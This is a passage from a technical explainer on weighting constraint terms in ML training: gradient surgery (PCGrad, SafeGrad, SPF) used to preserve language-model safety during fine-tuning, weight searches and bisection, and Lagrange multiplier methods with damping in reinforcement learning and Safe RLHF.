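| 1.5 | (0, 2.5) | −2.5η | −2.5η |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | 0 | −5η |
| 3 | (−3, 4) | +5η | −10η |

The constraint term falls only if λ is above 1, and the task loss falls only if λ is below 2. In general, when the gradients conflict, a small step lowers both terms if

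|∇L·∇C|/‖∇C‖² < λ < ‖∇L‖²/|∇L·∇C|

The upper limit divided by the lower one is 1/cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. In the example, cos φ is about −0.71, so the upper limit is twice the lower one. The range narrows as the gradients turn further apart. When they point in exactly opposite directions (cos φ = −1), the range vanishes and no weight can improve both terms. In the one-parameter example, this happens everywhere between θ = 0 and θ = 3.

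The limits on λ also depend on the lengths of the gradients. If the task gradient were ten times as long, λ would have to lie between 10 and 20. When fine-tuning starts from a model that is already safe, the constraint gradient may be very short, so even a slight conflict would require a large λ.

These calculations assume the slopes stay constant during the step. With λ = 1.5, the step changes only the second parameter. If the slope of C along that parameter increases by 100 per unit of distance, a learning rate above 0.008 makes C rise, even though the table shows it falling.

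Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict between gradients is harmless by itself, but they expect trouble when the gradients also differ greatly in length and curvature is high, meaning the slopes change quickly. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and a straight-line estimate of the step's effect overstates the gain on that gradient's task and understates the damage to the other task.

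### Gradient surgery

The method of Yu and colleagues, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. It leaves the gradients alone if their inner product is zero or positive. Otherwise, it replaces the task gradient with

∇L − (∇L·∇C/‖∇C‖²)∇C

In the example, the fraction is −5/5 = −1, so the result is (3, 1) + 1 × (−2, 1) = (1, 2), which is the combined gradient for λ = 1 in the table. It is perpendicular to the constraint gradient, so a small step along it leaves C unchanged. Projecting the task gradient is therefore the same as adding the constraint gradient with the smallest weight that stops C from rising.

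PCGrad also projects the constraint gradient, giving (−0.5, 1.5), and adds the two projected gradients to get (0.5, 3.5). This equals 1.5 times the task gradient plus 2 times the constraint gradient, which is the direction for λ = 4/3. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad's update is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change at every step.

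A developer can still multiply the constraint gradient by a weight λ before applying PCGrad. In the example, the effective weight is then (1 + λ)/(1 + λ/2), which lies between 1 and 2 for every positive λ. In general, PCGrad keeps the effective weight inside the range that improves both terms, so the developer can't use λ to give safety priority when the two conflict.

SafeGrad and safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), two defences for language models discussed below, project only the task gradient. If the developer then adds the constraint gradient with weight ρ, the effective weight is

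λ = ρ + |∇L·∇C|/‖∇C‖²

For a small step, C now falls exactly as fast as it would without the task loss, but the task loss can fall more slowly or even rise. In the example, ρ = 1 gives an effective weight of 2, at which the task loss stops falling, and any larger ρ makes it rise.

### Where surgery leads

Consider the one-parameter example again, with L = (θ − 3)² and C = θ². Fine-tuning usually starts from a safe model, so let training begin at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The constraint gradient is zero there, so the first step follows the task gradient to 0.6. From then on the gradients are exactly opposed, and each method behaves differently:

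| Method | Where θ ends up |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight, λ = 1 | 1.5 |
| PCGrad | 0.6 |
| Task gradient projected, no constraint gradient added | 0.6 |
| Task gradient projected, constraint gradient added | 0 |

PCGrad stalls at 0.6 because the two gradients are exactly opposed there, so projecting each gradient removes all of it. With another learning rate, it would have stalled somewhere else. Yu and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad with two tasks reaches either the minimum of L + C or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider the stall unlikely in practice because noise from random batches will rarely leave two gradients exactly opposed.

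In the last row of the table, θ returns to 0 for any positive ρ that keeps training stable, though the value of ρ affects how fast. The target of this kind of one-sided surgery is therefore the lowest possible C, and then the best task performance available at that C, rather than a compromise between the two terms.

This can do little harm to task performance if the model has many parameters. In the earlier example, a second parameter affected only the task, so L = (θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 3)² and C = θ₁². With ρ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.25, once θ₁ has moved away from zero, every step halves both θ₁ and the error in θ₂. Training ends near θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 3, which a fixed weight reaches only as λ goes to infinity. A large fixed weight gets close, but makes θ₂ converge slowly.

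Surgery still does not use the constraint level ε. If the requirement were C ≤ 1, the best feasible model would have θ₁ = 1, and surgery would overshoot it, as a very large weight would.

Adam's rescaling can undo the projection, so the geometric guarantee holds for the gradient but not for the actual change in the parameters. If the projected gradient is steady at (1, 2), Adam moves both parameters at the same speed, as if the gradient were (1, 1). The inner product of (1, 1) with the constraint gradient is −1, so C rises despite the projection. Yu and colleagues suggest passing the altered gradient to the developer's existing optimiser, and both SafeGrad and SPF use AdamW, a variant of Adam.

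With several constraints, removing the conflict with one gradient can create a conflict with another. The result depends on the order of the projections, which PCGrad picks at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse. It also argues that if random ordering matters so much in practice, removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be the right idea.

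### SafeGrad

When companies let customers fine-tune a language model, some customers' data may contain harmful examples, which weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defends against this with one-sided surgery. It projects the customer's task gradient whenever it conflicts with a safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient with a weight of ρ = 1. The constraint term is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, measured on a small set of harmful requests with safe answers.

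Yi and colleagues first measured how the conflict depends on the share of harmful examples in the customer's data. With none, the cosine between the task and safety gradients was 0.02. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, −0.09 at half, −0.13 at three quarters and −0.16 when all of it was harmful.

They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples for ten epochs (passes through the data). Defences that needed safety examples could use 100. The table gives Gemma's results on classifying text as positive or negative. A separate model judged the answers to 1,000 harmful requests.

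| Training | Harmful answers, 5% of data harmful | Harmful answers, 25% harmful | Task accuracy, 25% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.0% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.3% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.3% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.9% |

SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between the two kinds of data and discourages large changes to the model. PTST leaves out the safety instructions during training and restores them afterwards. SafeInstr did as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data was harmful, but far worse at 25%. SafeGrad's results were similar on the other two models, with averages of 2.9% for Llama and 5.8% for Qwen. On school mathematics, SafeGrad raised average task accuracy to 66.2%, from 60.0% with no defence.

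Yi and colleagues blame gradient conflict for the failure of the older methods, but the conflict they measured is too mild to explain it alone. At a cosine of −0.16, the upper limit of the range of λ that improves both terms is about 39 times the lower limit, and at −0.05 it is 400 times. If the two gradients were equally long, a plain sum with a weight of 1 would improve both terms even on entirely harmful data, provided the steps were small. For the plain sum to fail, the safety gradient would have to be much shorter than the task gradient, or the weight much too low.

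SafeInstr probably gave the safety term a low weight. With 100 safety examples among 1,100, sampling every example equally often gives that term a weight of about 0.1. SafeGrad draws a separate batch of safety examples at every step and gives it a weight of 1, so comparing the two methods changes the weight about tenfold as well as adding the projection. The baselines don't include a plain weighted sum with weights of 1 and above.

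The choice of constraint term contributed too. With 20% harmful data, models trained with SafeInstr gave harmful answers to 32.7% of requests. A version of SafeGrad that used the ordinary cross-entropy on safe answers reduced this to 11.7%, and the version with KL divergence reduced it to 4.4%. KL divergence also needed far fewer examples. With ten, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for cross-entropy, perhaps because the original model's full set of predictions carries more information than one correct answer. However, the KL version used the most memory-hours, nearly four times as many as undefended fine-tuning, while the cross-entropy version used about twice as many as undefended fine-tuning.

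### Removing the conflict without adding a safety gradient

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object to fixed weights partly because the right weight depends on the task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of data, using a loss of α times the safety loss plus (1 − α) times the task loss, and looked for values of α that improved task performance usefully without making the model much less safe. The range of such values was fairly wide for code but narrow for mathematics, and the ranges for some tasks barely overlapped.

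The paper is inconsistent about what α does. In the formula, α multiplies the safety loss, so a larger α should favour safety. According to the text, however, a larger α improved task performance and made the model less safe. One of the two must be reversed, but the finding that the usable range of α varies between tasks doesn't depend on which.

The other complaint is that protection wears off. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama answered after training on harmless database queries.

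| Training | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 1.5% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| DeepAlign | 1.5% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

DeepAlign was the best of the older defences. It also trains on safety examples, and it tries to keep the model refusing beyond the first few words of an answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicting gradients that push the model out of a safe region.

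A fixed weight should also produce a gradual decline when training starts from a safe model. In the one-parameter example with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, training moves θ from 0 to 0.6, then 0.96, and eventually 1.5. C rises from 0 to 0.36, then 0.92, and eventually 2.25. The optimisation is working correctly, but the weight was too low for the requirement from the start, and a short run ends too early to show this.

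SPF removes conflicting parts of the task gradient but never adds a safety gradient. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method, found that safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions. In Llama, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. The main directions from a single safety example also closely matched those from a full batch. SPF therefore computes the safety gradient at each step from one example, a question about bypassing safety checks paired with a refusal. If the safety gradient conflicts with the task gradient, SPF removes the safety gradient's strongest directions from the task gradient, separately for each matrix of parameters.

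This removes more than PCGrad's projection does, and the result is generally not a weighted sum of the two gradients. Removing ten to twenty directions per matrix almost eliminated unsafe answers with little effect on the task, but removing 100 or more noticeably lowered math accuracy.

After five epochs on the database queries, Llama answered 0.0% of harmful requests with SPF and 28.5% without it. Mistral-7B answered 4.2% with SPF and 34.5% without it. Task scores were almost the same as without a defence. In a test that combined mathematics with harmful data, the share of harmful requests answered was 0.0% with SPF, 1.5% with DeepAlign and 29.4% with mixed-in safety examples. Accuracy in mathematics was 84.7% with SPF and 84.9% with undefended training. SPF took 1.61 GPU-hours instead of 1.26. In longer runs, the share of harmful requests answered fell towards zero.

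Mistral became safer than it was before fine-tuning, when it answered 23.6% of harmful requests. This is surprising because SPF contains no term that rewards safety. Zhang and colleagues explain that some task updates happen to improve safety, and that SPF keeps these updates and removes the harmful part of the rest. Results on purely harmful data fit this explanation. Updates that improve safety should be rare in that data, and SPF brought Mistral back only to 24.0%, about the same as before fine-tuning.

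The theory behind SPF is weaker than the results. One proof shows that the projection barely slows task learning if the removed directions are unrelated to the task gradient, but SPF exists because those directions tend to oppose that gradient. Another shows that the safety loss can rise only a limited amount, because each projected step changes it only through curvature. Both proofs are for plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW.

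### Does harmless data conflict with safety?

Yi and colleagues concluded from a cosine of 0.02 that harmless data doesn't conflict with safety, but Zhang and colleagues found mostly negative cosines on harmless mathematics and code.

The findings may be compatible, because an average cosine of 0.02 can include many steps where the cosine is negative. Zhang and colleagues tracked the cosine at each step and reported that it fluctuated around zero and was often negative. The studies also used different data. The default task for Yi and colleagues is to judge whether an input is positive or negative. Training on mathematics and database queries probably changes the model more, because they require long answers in a new style.

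The task can't be the whole explanation, however. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama on the same positive-or-negative task and found conflicts in a large fraction of steps, even though they added no harmful examples to the task data. Their safety loss is more demanding because it requires the model to refuse even when the training code switches off the internal units most involved in refusing. The amount of conflict may therefore depend on the constraint term as much as on the customer's data.

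The sign of the cosine is also poor evidence by itself that the objectives are opposed, because two unrelated gradients have a negative inner product about half the time by chance. Changes in behaviour are more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that training on harmless code raised the share of harmful requests that undefended Llama answered from 1.5% to 28.5% within five epochs, and training on harmless mathematics raised it to 7.6%. If those results hold more widely, a provider can't safely switch off its defence for customers whose data looks harmless.

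### Would a well-chosen weight do as well?

Gradient surgery comes from multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks and the developer wants it to do well on all of them. Yu and colleagues reported large gains from the method, including more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning. Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on such gains.

Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several similar methods with a plain sum of the losses, in which every weight is 1, on three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks. They trained the plain sum with the usual techniques against overfitting and instability, and no method consistently beat it. They attribute PCGrad's earlier advantage on the robot tasks to researchers not normalising the rewards when they trained the plain sum. PCGrad was also about 35 times slower on a dataset with 40 tasks, because it needs a separate gradient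 for each task. With one constraint there are only two gradients, so the slowdown is much smaller.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues traced the whole trade-off curve instead of testing one set of weights. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying a weight. PCGrad and similar methods gave results on the same curve as the fixed weights. The effective weights of these methods barely changed during most runs, so in practice the methods behaved like fixed weights, though no one had picked the values.

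When Romanian replaced Chinese, a fixed weighting did better on new text than every specialised method. Xin and colleagues also found that choosing the learning rate from a coarse grid of three values caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, so a new method can appear better just because the baseline was badly tuned. But tuning takes a lot of compute. Each of their curves required training 54 models, one for each combination of nine sampling shares and six learning rates.

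These studies don't settle the question for safety. Xin and colleagues covered only supervised learning, and neither study had a requirement that took priority over the task. A fine-tuning provider also doesn't know what share of a customer's data is harmful. The results for SafeInstr suggest that a weight that works when 5% of the data is harmful can fail when 25% is. Gradient surgery adjusts the effective weight without anyone measuring that share.

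The alternative is a fixed weight large enough for the worst case, and the SafeGrad experiments give some indication of how much this would reduce task accuracy. Yi and colleagues kept the projection and varied the safety weight ρ from 0.5 to 100. Harmful answers fell from 4.4% to a low of 3.4%, and task accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. At ρ = 100, the method must be close to a plain weighted sum. If the cosine between the two gradients were −0.05, the task gradient would have to be 2,000 times as long as the safety gradient for the projection to add as much weight as ρ does. A large fixed weight alone might therefore have provided most of the safety while reducing accuracy by about one point, although only a run without the projection could confirm this.

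Gao and colleagues tested their method with and without projection. With projection, which they apply to one randomly chosen gradient per step, the model reached 92% accuracy on the positive-or-negative task. A plain sum with a weight of 1 reached only 59%, not far above guessing. Five kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded 10% to 15% of the time against the model trained with the plain sum, compared with at most 1% against the model trained with their method. Projecting both gradients at every step, as the original gradient surgery method PCGrad does, raised accuracy only to 66%.

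If both methods were minimising the same two terms, a plain sum at its exact minimum couldn't do worse than the other method on both. The failure suggests that training stopped far from the minimum, or that the test results don't reflect the training losses. The combination of conflict, unequal gradients and high curvature described by Yu and colleagues could have kept training from getting close to the minimum, as could an unsuitable learning rate. All of these experiments used the same learning rate. Telling these explanations apart would require varying both the weight and the learning rate for the plain sum, but Gao and colleagues varied the weight only for the full method, which includes the projection.

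## How is the weight chosen, and can training set it?

A comparison with a fixed weight is fair only if the weight is well chosen, and testing each candidate usually takes a full training run. Developers search for the weight by hand, raise it on a schedule, or set it from the lengths of the gradients of the original loss and the constraint term. They can also make the weight a multiplier, which training adjusts in response to violations. A multiplier can reach a suitable weight in one run instead of several, but developers still have to choose settings for how it adjusts, and the method has left some reinforcement-learning agents well over their constraint limits.

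### Searching with held-out data

The right weight can lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, so developers often train models with values such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and compare them on data held out from training. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of constraints. Trying every combination of five values for each of three weights takes 125 runs. Choosing each weight at random for 125 runs tests 125 values of each weight instead of five, which helps if one weight matters much more than the others.

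*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* used random search for a model that predicts kidney failure, with data on 67,901 patients. Its three weights penalise gaps in true positive rates between white patients and Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients. The search rated each set of weights by five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models on different four-fifths of the data and tests each on the remaining fifth. It chose the set with the lowest value of

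αU + (1 − α)A

U is the share of the unpenalised model's unfairness that remains. A is the accuracy lost, as a share of the gap between the unpenalised model's accuracy and 50%. The developer still has to choose α, but it is easier to interpret than λ because U and A have the same scale. With α = 0.5 and an unpenalised accuracy of 95%, removing a tenth of the unfairness offsets a loss of 4.5 percentage points of accuracy.

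Thirty versions of the score, with different values of α and ways of averaging over groups, selected only five distinct sets of weights. One of these sets reduced the average gap from 7 percentage points to 1 with no visible loss of accuracy, but the gap for Asian patients, the smallest group, fell only from 15 points to 10.

Fixed weights clearly beat the constrained methods in this study. Some of the constrained models identified only 4% to 14% of the patients who went on to kidney failure, compared with 38% for the unpenalised model, and others had an accuracy of 40%. But the penalised model was tuned by a search, while the constrained methods ran mostly with their software's default settings. The search was practical only because logistic regression trains quickly, since testing forty candidate sets with five folds each takes 200 training runs.

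### When the search fails

If the requirement has a constraint level, a developer can take the smallest weight that meets it. Troxell and colleagues did this for a model that predicts the wages of 1,200 employees. The average prediction error had to be within 0.0001 of zero in both groups for each of five attributes, such as gender and age, which makes ten constraints.

| Weight λ | Constraints met | Mean squared error |
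|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |

The search therefore selected a weight of 100. Troxell and colleagues' own method, a final layer that adjusts a batch of predictions until they meet the constraints, also met all ten, with an error of 0.0834. So the constraints added little error, and most of the extra error came from the way the penalty enforced them. However, the layer has the advantage of adjusting predictions as a group, which an ordinary network can't do.

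The search found no usable weight for the loan data. The data covered 2,102 applications from small businesses in the United States, and the model predicted which would default. The constraints allowed its average score to differ by at most 0.01 between rural and other businesses, and between new and established ones. Troxell and colleagues repeated the experiment on 25 random splits of the data. Small increases in λ often made the model predict default for every business or for none, whether the penalty used squares or absolute values. The size of the violation also varied widely between the validation and test data.

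They gave up on tuning and reported only λ = 1,000. The model then met the constraints by predicting the same class for every business, and the area under its ROC curve, a measure of how well its scores separate defaulters from the rest, fell by about 45%. A model that gives everyone the same score has no gap between groups, so training can always meet the constraints this way. This solution may start to have the lowest total loss at a weight only slightly above those that leave the requirement unmet. The learning rate may also have contributed, since a large weight makes training unstable unless the steps are small.

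More data didn't prevent the collapse. Troxell and colleagues trained five kinds of network to recognise smiles in more than 200,000 photographs of faces, with a limit of 0.001 on differences in average score. The validation search prioritised meeting this limit and chose very large weights. All five networks were 50% accurate, compared with 81% to 92% with the extra layer.

A weight that passes on validation data can still fail on new data. In another experiment with 32 artificial datasets and a limit of 0.05, models with weights chosen on validation data violated the limit on 11 of them. On seven of these, the gap was about seven times the limit or more, and on four it was over 15 times the limit. Choosing the smallest weight that passes makes such failures more likely, because it favours models that passed by luck. A developer can reduce the risk by requiring the gap on validation data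 to be below the limit by some margin.

### Bisection

With one constraint and a numerical target, a developer can use the result of each training run to choose the next weight. Bisection starts with one weight that is too low and one that is too high, tries a value in between, and keeps the half of the range that contains the weight needed to hit the target.

Ramirez and colleagues replicated an earlier experiment of this kind with a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had to keep at most 50% of its connections active, to within one percentage point. They chose each new weight by halving the range on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root of the product of its two ends.

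| Run | Weight λ | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Upper end | 1 | 25.3% |
| 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven training runs. In a separate timing test, Ramirez and colleagues found that one run of this kind takes about eight minutes, so seven would take nearly an hour. A run that adjusts the weight during training takes about as long as one with a fixed weight, and they cite the original experiment as evidence that a single adjusting run can reach the target.

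They also argue that overshooting the target harms performance, but this table gives little support for that. All seven models had a training accuracy of at least 99.96%, including the one with only a quarter of its connections active, so on this easy task a wrong weight barely reduced training accuracy. The experiment does measure how much work the search takes.

Bisection relies on a larger weight giving a lower C. If two runs stop in different local minima, or the measurements are noisy, the search can discard the half that contains the answer. Bisection is also harder to use with two constraints, because changing one weight affects both constraints, so there is no single range to halve.

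### Schedules and balanced gradients

Some developers change the weight during training instead. They start it at zero so that the model learns the task first, then increase it. Song and Lee describe a 2019 method by Nandwani and colleagues in which the weight never falls, and the size of each increase depends on how badly the model violates the constraint.

Raising the weight on a schedule avoids having to guess its final value, but the schedule needs a rule for when to stop. In the one-parameter example, where L = (θ − 3)² and C = θ², a weight of 2 is just enough to meet the requirement C ≤ 1. If the schedule continues to 5, θ falls to 0.5 and the task loss rises from 4 to 6.25, even though the requirement was already met. Overshooting matters less for the logical rules in Song and Lee's experiments, where the goal is to have no violations.

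Song and Lee also note that the 2019 study tested its schedule with only one kind of constraint term, so the term may have caused the good results. In their own 2024 experiments on three language tasks, projecting the gradients worked better than either a fixed or a rising weight.

Another approach is to give the two gradients the same length at every step, by setting

λ = ‖∇L‖/‖∇C‖

This stops a term from dominating just because of its units. GradNorm, a multi-task learning method, works on a similar principle. It gradually adjusts the weights and allows larger gradients for tasks the model is learning slowly.

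But balancing the gradients doesn't set a target for C. At θ = 2 in the one-parameter example, the gradients are −2 and 4, so the formula sets λ to 0.5 and the weighted gradients cancel. The same happens everywhere between 0 and 3, so if training starts in that range, θ never moves, whether or not the model meets the constraint. GradNorm's slower adjustment would change the path, but it has no target for C either. The formula also fails when C is a KL divergence from the original model, because C's gradient is zero when fine-tuning begins and the formula divides by its size.

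### Deriving the multiplier update

When λ is constant, ε doesn't affect which model minimizes the loss L + λ(C − ε), but it can when λ varies. Suppose an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 for each model to make this loss as large as possible. If C is above ε, the opponent can increase the loss without limit by raising λ. If C is at or below ε, the term λ(C − ε) can't be positive, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves a loss of L. The model with the lowest loss against this opponent is therefore the one with the lowest L among those that satisfy C ≤ ε.

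This suggests lowering the loss with respect to θ while raising it with respect to λ. The slope of the loss with respect to λ is C − ε, so a gradient step upwards is

λ ← max(0, λ + η_d(C − ε))

The multiplier step size, η_d, sets how fast the weight λ reacts, and the maximum keeps it from becoming negative. The update for θ is the same as before, with the current λ. When η_d is zero, λ stays at its starting value, so a fixed weight is a special case of this method.

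In the one-parameter example with ε = 1, suppose training starts at θ = 3 and λ = 0, with both step sizes equal to 0.1. C is 9, so λ rises by 0.1 × (9 − 1) = 0.8. The gradient for θ is then 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so θ falls by 0.48 to 2.52.

| Step | Weight λ | Parameter θ | Constraint term C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.52 | 6.35 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.94 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 2.33 |
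| 4 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 1.81 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The weight λ approaches 2, the value that matches the requirement, without anyone supplying it. It can stop changing only if C equals ε, or if λ is zero and C is at or below ε. So if the procedure converges, the model meets the constraint on the data used for the update.

The step size η_d depends on the units of C. Switching C from fractions to percentage points makes violations 100 times larger and the matching weight 100 times smaller, so η_d has to be 10,000 times smaller.

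The multiplier update also needs only the value of C, not its gradient, so it can use the actual approval rates of two groups while the update for θ uses a differentiable surrogate. Cotter and colleagues' method for rate constraints works this way.

### The test with a 70% target

In the earlier test, a classifier's average predicted probability had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed weights, and none brought the average within a percentage point of that target. They also tried the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, and 15 of them brought the average within that range.

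| Multiplier step size | Final weight λ | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 50.3% |
| 0.00046 | 0.87 | 51.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.63 | 59.6% |
| 0.00215 | 1.86 | 70.0% |
| 0.0046 to 100 | 1.83 | 69.9% to 70.0% |

The five runs that failed used the smallest step sizes, one of which was zero. They failed because the weight λ grew too little. The initial violation was about 0.2, so 10,000 updates with a step size of 0.0001 add only about 0.2 to λ. Longer training would probably have fixed the four runs with nonzero step sizes.

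A finer grid might have included a fixed weight that works, but the usable range was much wider for step sizes than for fixed weights. The multiplier's higher accuracy doesn't show that it reached a better trade-off, because the closest fixed weight overshot the target. The problem was also easy, with artificial data and no noise from random batches.

The extra computation raised the median time only slightly, from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds on this problem (about 5%) and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes when limiting active connections (about 2%). These differences are no larger than the normal variation between runs. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that the model can't satisfy the constraint.

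Random batches make the multiplier less reliable. In the earlier example, the two groups have equal approval rates, but with 16 people from each in a batch, the absolute gap averages about 0.14 by chance. If the developer sets ε to 0.05 and updates the multiplier from each batch, the weight keeps rising even though the real gap is zero. Measuring C on a larger sample before each multiplier update avoids most of this problem.

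The update can continue after training. Troxell and colleagues adjust a penalty multiplier while their model makes predictions in small batches, raising it after batches whose gap is above the limit and lowering it after batches whose gap is below the limit. They prove that the average gap per batch, weighted by batch size, is at or below the limit in the long run, although individual batches can exceed it.

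### Why multipliers oscillate

A multiplier used as the weight keeps rising while the model violates the constraint. By the time the violation ends, the weight may be much too high, and it falls only after the model has become too cautious.

An extreme case has L = −θ, C = θ and ε = 1, so the matching weight is 1. Start at θ = 2 and λ = 1, with both step sizes equal to 0.5. After three steps θ has fallen to 0.80, inside the limit, but λ has risen to 2.03. Because λ is still above 1, θ keeps falling, to about −0.02 after six steps. Then λ drops below 1 and θ rises. After 12 steps θ is back at about 2, and the cycle repeats. The quadratic example settled because its task loss curves upwards, which slows θ as it approaches the minimum, but the linear loss here has no curvature to slow θ.

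Proportional-integral (PI) control, a standard technique in engineering, damps the cycle. The multiplier in the basic update is a running total of past violations, which is the integral part. PI control adds a proportional part that responds to the current violation, so the update for θ uses the weight

λ + κ(C − ε)

where κ is the damping strength. With κ = 1 in the same example, the weight on the first step is 2.5 instead of 1.5, and it falls as soon as the violation shrinks. After 12 steps θ is about 1.02.

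The augmented Lagrangian, a classical method from the 1960s, leads to almost the same formula. It adds a squared penalty to the loss:

L + λ(C − ε) + (ρ/2)(C − ε)²

The gradient of this loss is ∇L + [λ + ρ(C − ε)]∇C, so the penalty strength ρ has the same role as κ. Ramirez and colleagues cite a proof that the two methods are equivalent. The squared penalty alone would leave a small violation, as in the earlier examples, but with the multiplier, the violation can shrink to zero without ρ growing to infinity.

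Damping can also reach targets that no fixed weight reaches. In the earlier example with L = cos x and C = sin x, the best feasible point was a maximum of the weighted sum, so gradient descent moved away from it. The squared penalty bends the loss upwards around that point. The second derivative there is −1/cos x without the penalty, and the penalty adds ρcos²x, so the point becomes a local minimum if

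ρ > 1/cos³x

For ε = 0.6, this means ρ must be above 1.95. Ramirez and colleagues used ρ = 12 and reached the right answer for limits from 0.1 to 0.8. Without damping, the multiplier either oscillated or got stuck at an end of the range. By the formula, a limit of 0.9 needs ρ just above 12, so 12 probably wouldn't work there. The required damping depends on the problem, and a developer usually can't calculate it in advance.

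### Multipliers in reinforcement learning

Oscillation is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent's behaviour can change faster than the multiplier. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, respond with a correction that applies only during a violation. It adds

α(C − ε)/‖∇C‖²

to the weight, where α sets what fraction of the violation to remove. The formula comes from a straight-line estimate of the shortest step back to the limit. Where C is steep, a short step is enough, so the correction is small. Where C is flat, it is larger. They report faster returns to safety in navigation and movement tasks. However, the method adds α to the settings that a developer has to choose, and in practice it also clips and smooths the factor 1/‖∇C‖².

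A single multiplier that applies the same penalty everywhere can also make an agent too cautious in safe situations and still leave it reckless in dangerous ones. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a second network that outputs a separate weight for each situation. Such a network can worsen oscillation, because raising the weight in one dangerous situation also raises it in similar ones that are safe. They stabilise it with the augmented Lagrangian and report better safety and task performance than existing methods. They are sceptical of the main alternative, PI control with an extra term for the rate of change, because it adds settings and, in another study they cite, often did no better than the ordinary multiplier.

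A multiplier may not enforce its limit, as a driving experiment from September 2026 shows. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used Proximal Policy Optimization with a multiplier as their baseline and set a limit of 25 on the average cost of an episode. In the hardest setting, they trained ten agents and tested each on 50 episodes. The cost exceeded 25 in 39.2% of episodes and exceeded 100 in 31.6%.

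The limit applies to the average cost, so a single episode may exceed it. But if nearly a third of episodes had costs above 100, the average must be at least 33, so the agents exceeded the real limit too. The same calculation gives an average of at least 27 in the medium setting. This may be partly because the tests used each agent's preferred action, while training sampled actions at random. The multiplier may also have adjusted too slowly, since it changed only once every 20,000 steps, or 50 times in a run of a million steps.

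Tetteh and Fleming hoped to make the multiplier respond to danger earlier. They used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how closely each scene matched descriptions of danger, and added the average score to the multiplier update. In the racing task, where they examined this in detail, the addition barely changed the multiplier, and the scores didn't rise before collisions. The effect may have been so small because the scores lie between 0 and 1, while the cost can exceed its limit by dozens of units. The multiplier still worked as usual, so the result is evidence only against the extra signal.

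Ramirez and colleagues recommend starting with the plain multiplier and adding damping only if it oscillates. They concede that no current method works as reliably without tuning as Adam does for ordinary training.

### Multipliers for language models

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), was an early use of multipliers to make a language model safer. It trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. It then updates the language model and the multiplier together to make the language model more helpful while keeping expected harm within a limit. Later work has tried to make this process more stable.

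L3Ms, presented in 2025, replaces the explicit multiplier with a logarithmic barrier. In its basic form, the barrier changes the loss to

L − μ log(ε − C)

where μ is a small positive number. The gradient is ∇L + [μ/(ε − C)]∇C, so the effective weight rises steeply as the model approaches the limit. For the quadratic example with ε = 1, the minimum moves towards the limit as μ shrinks:

| Barrier strength μ | Parameter θ | Constraint term C | Effective weight |
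|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2.08 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 2.01 |

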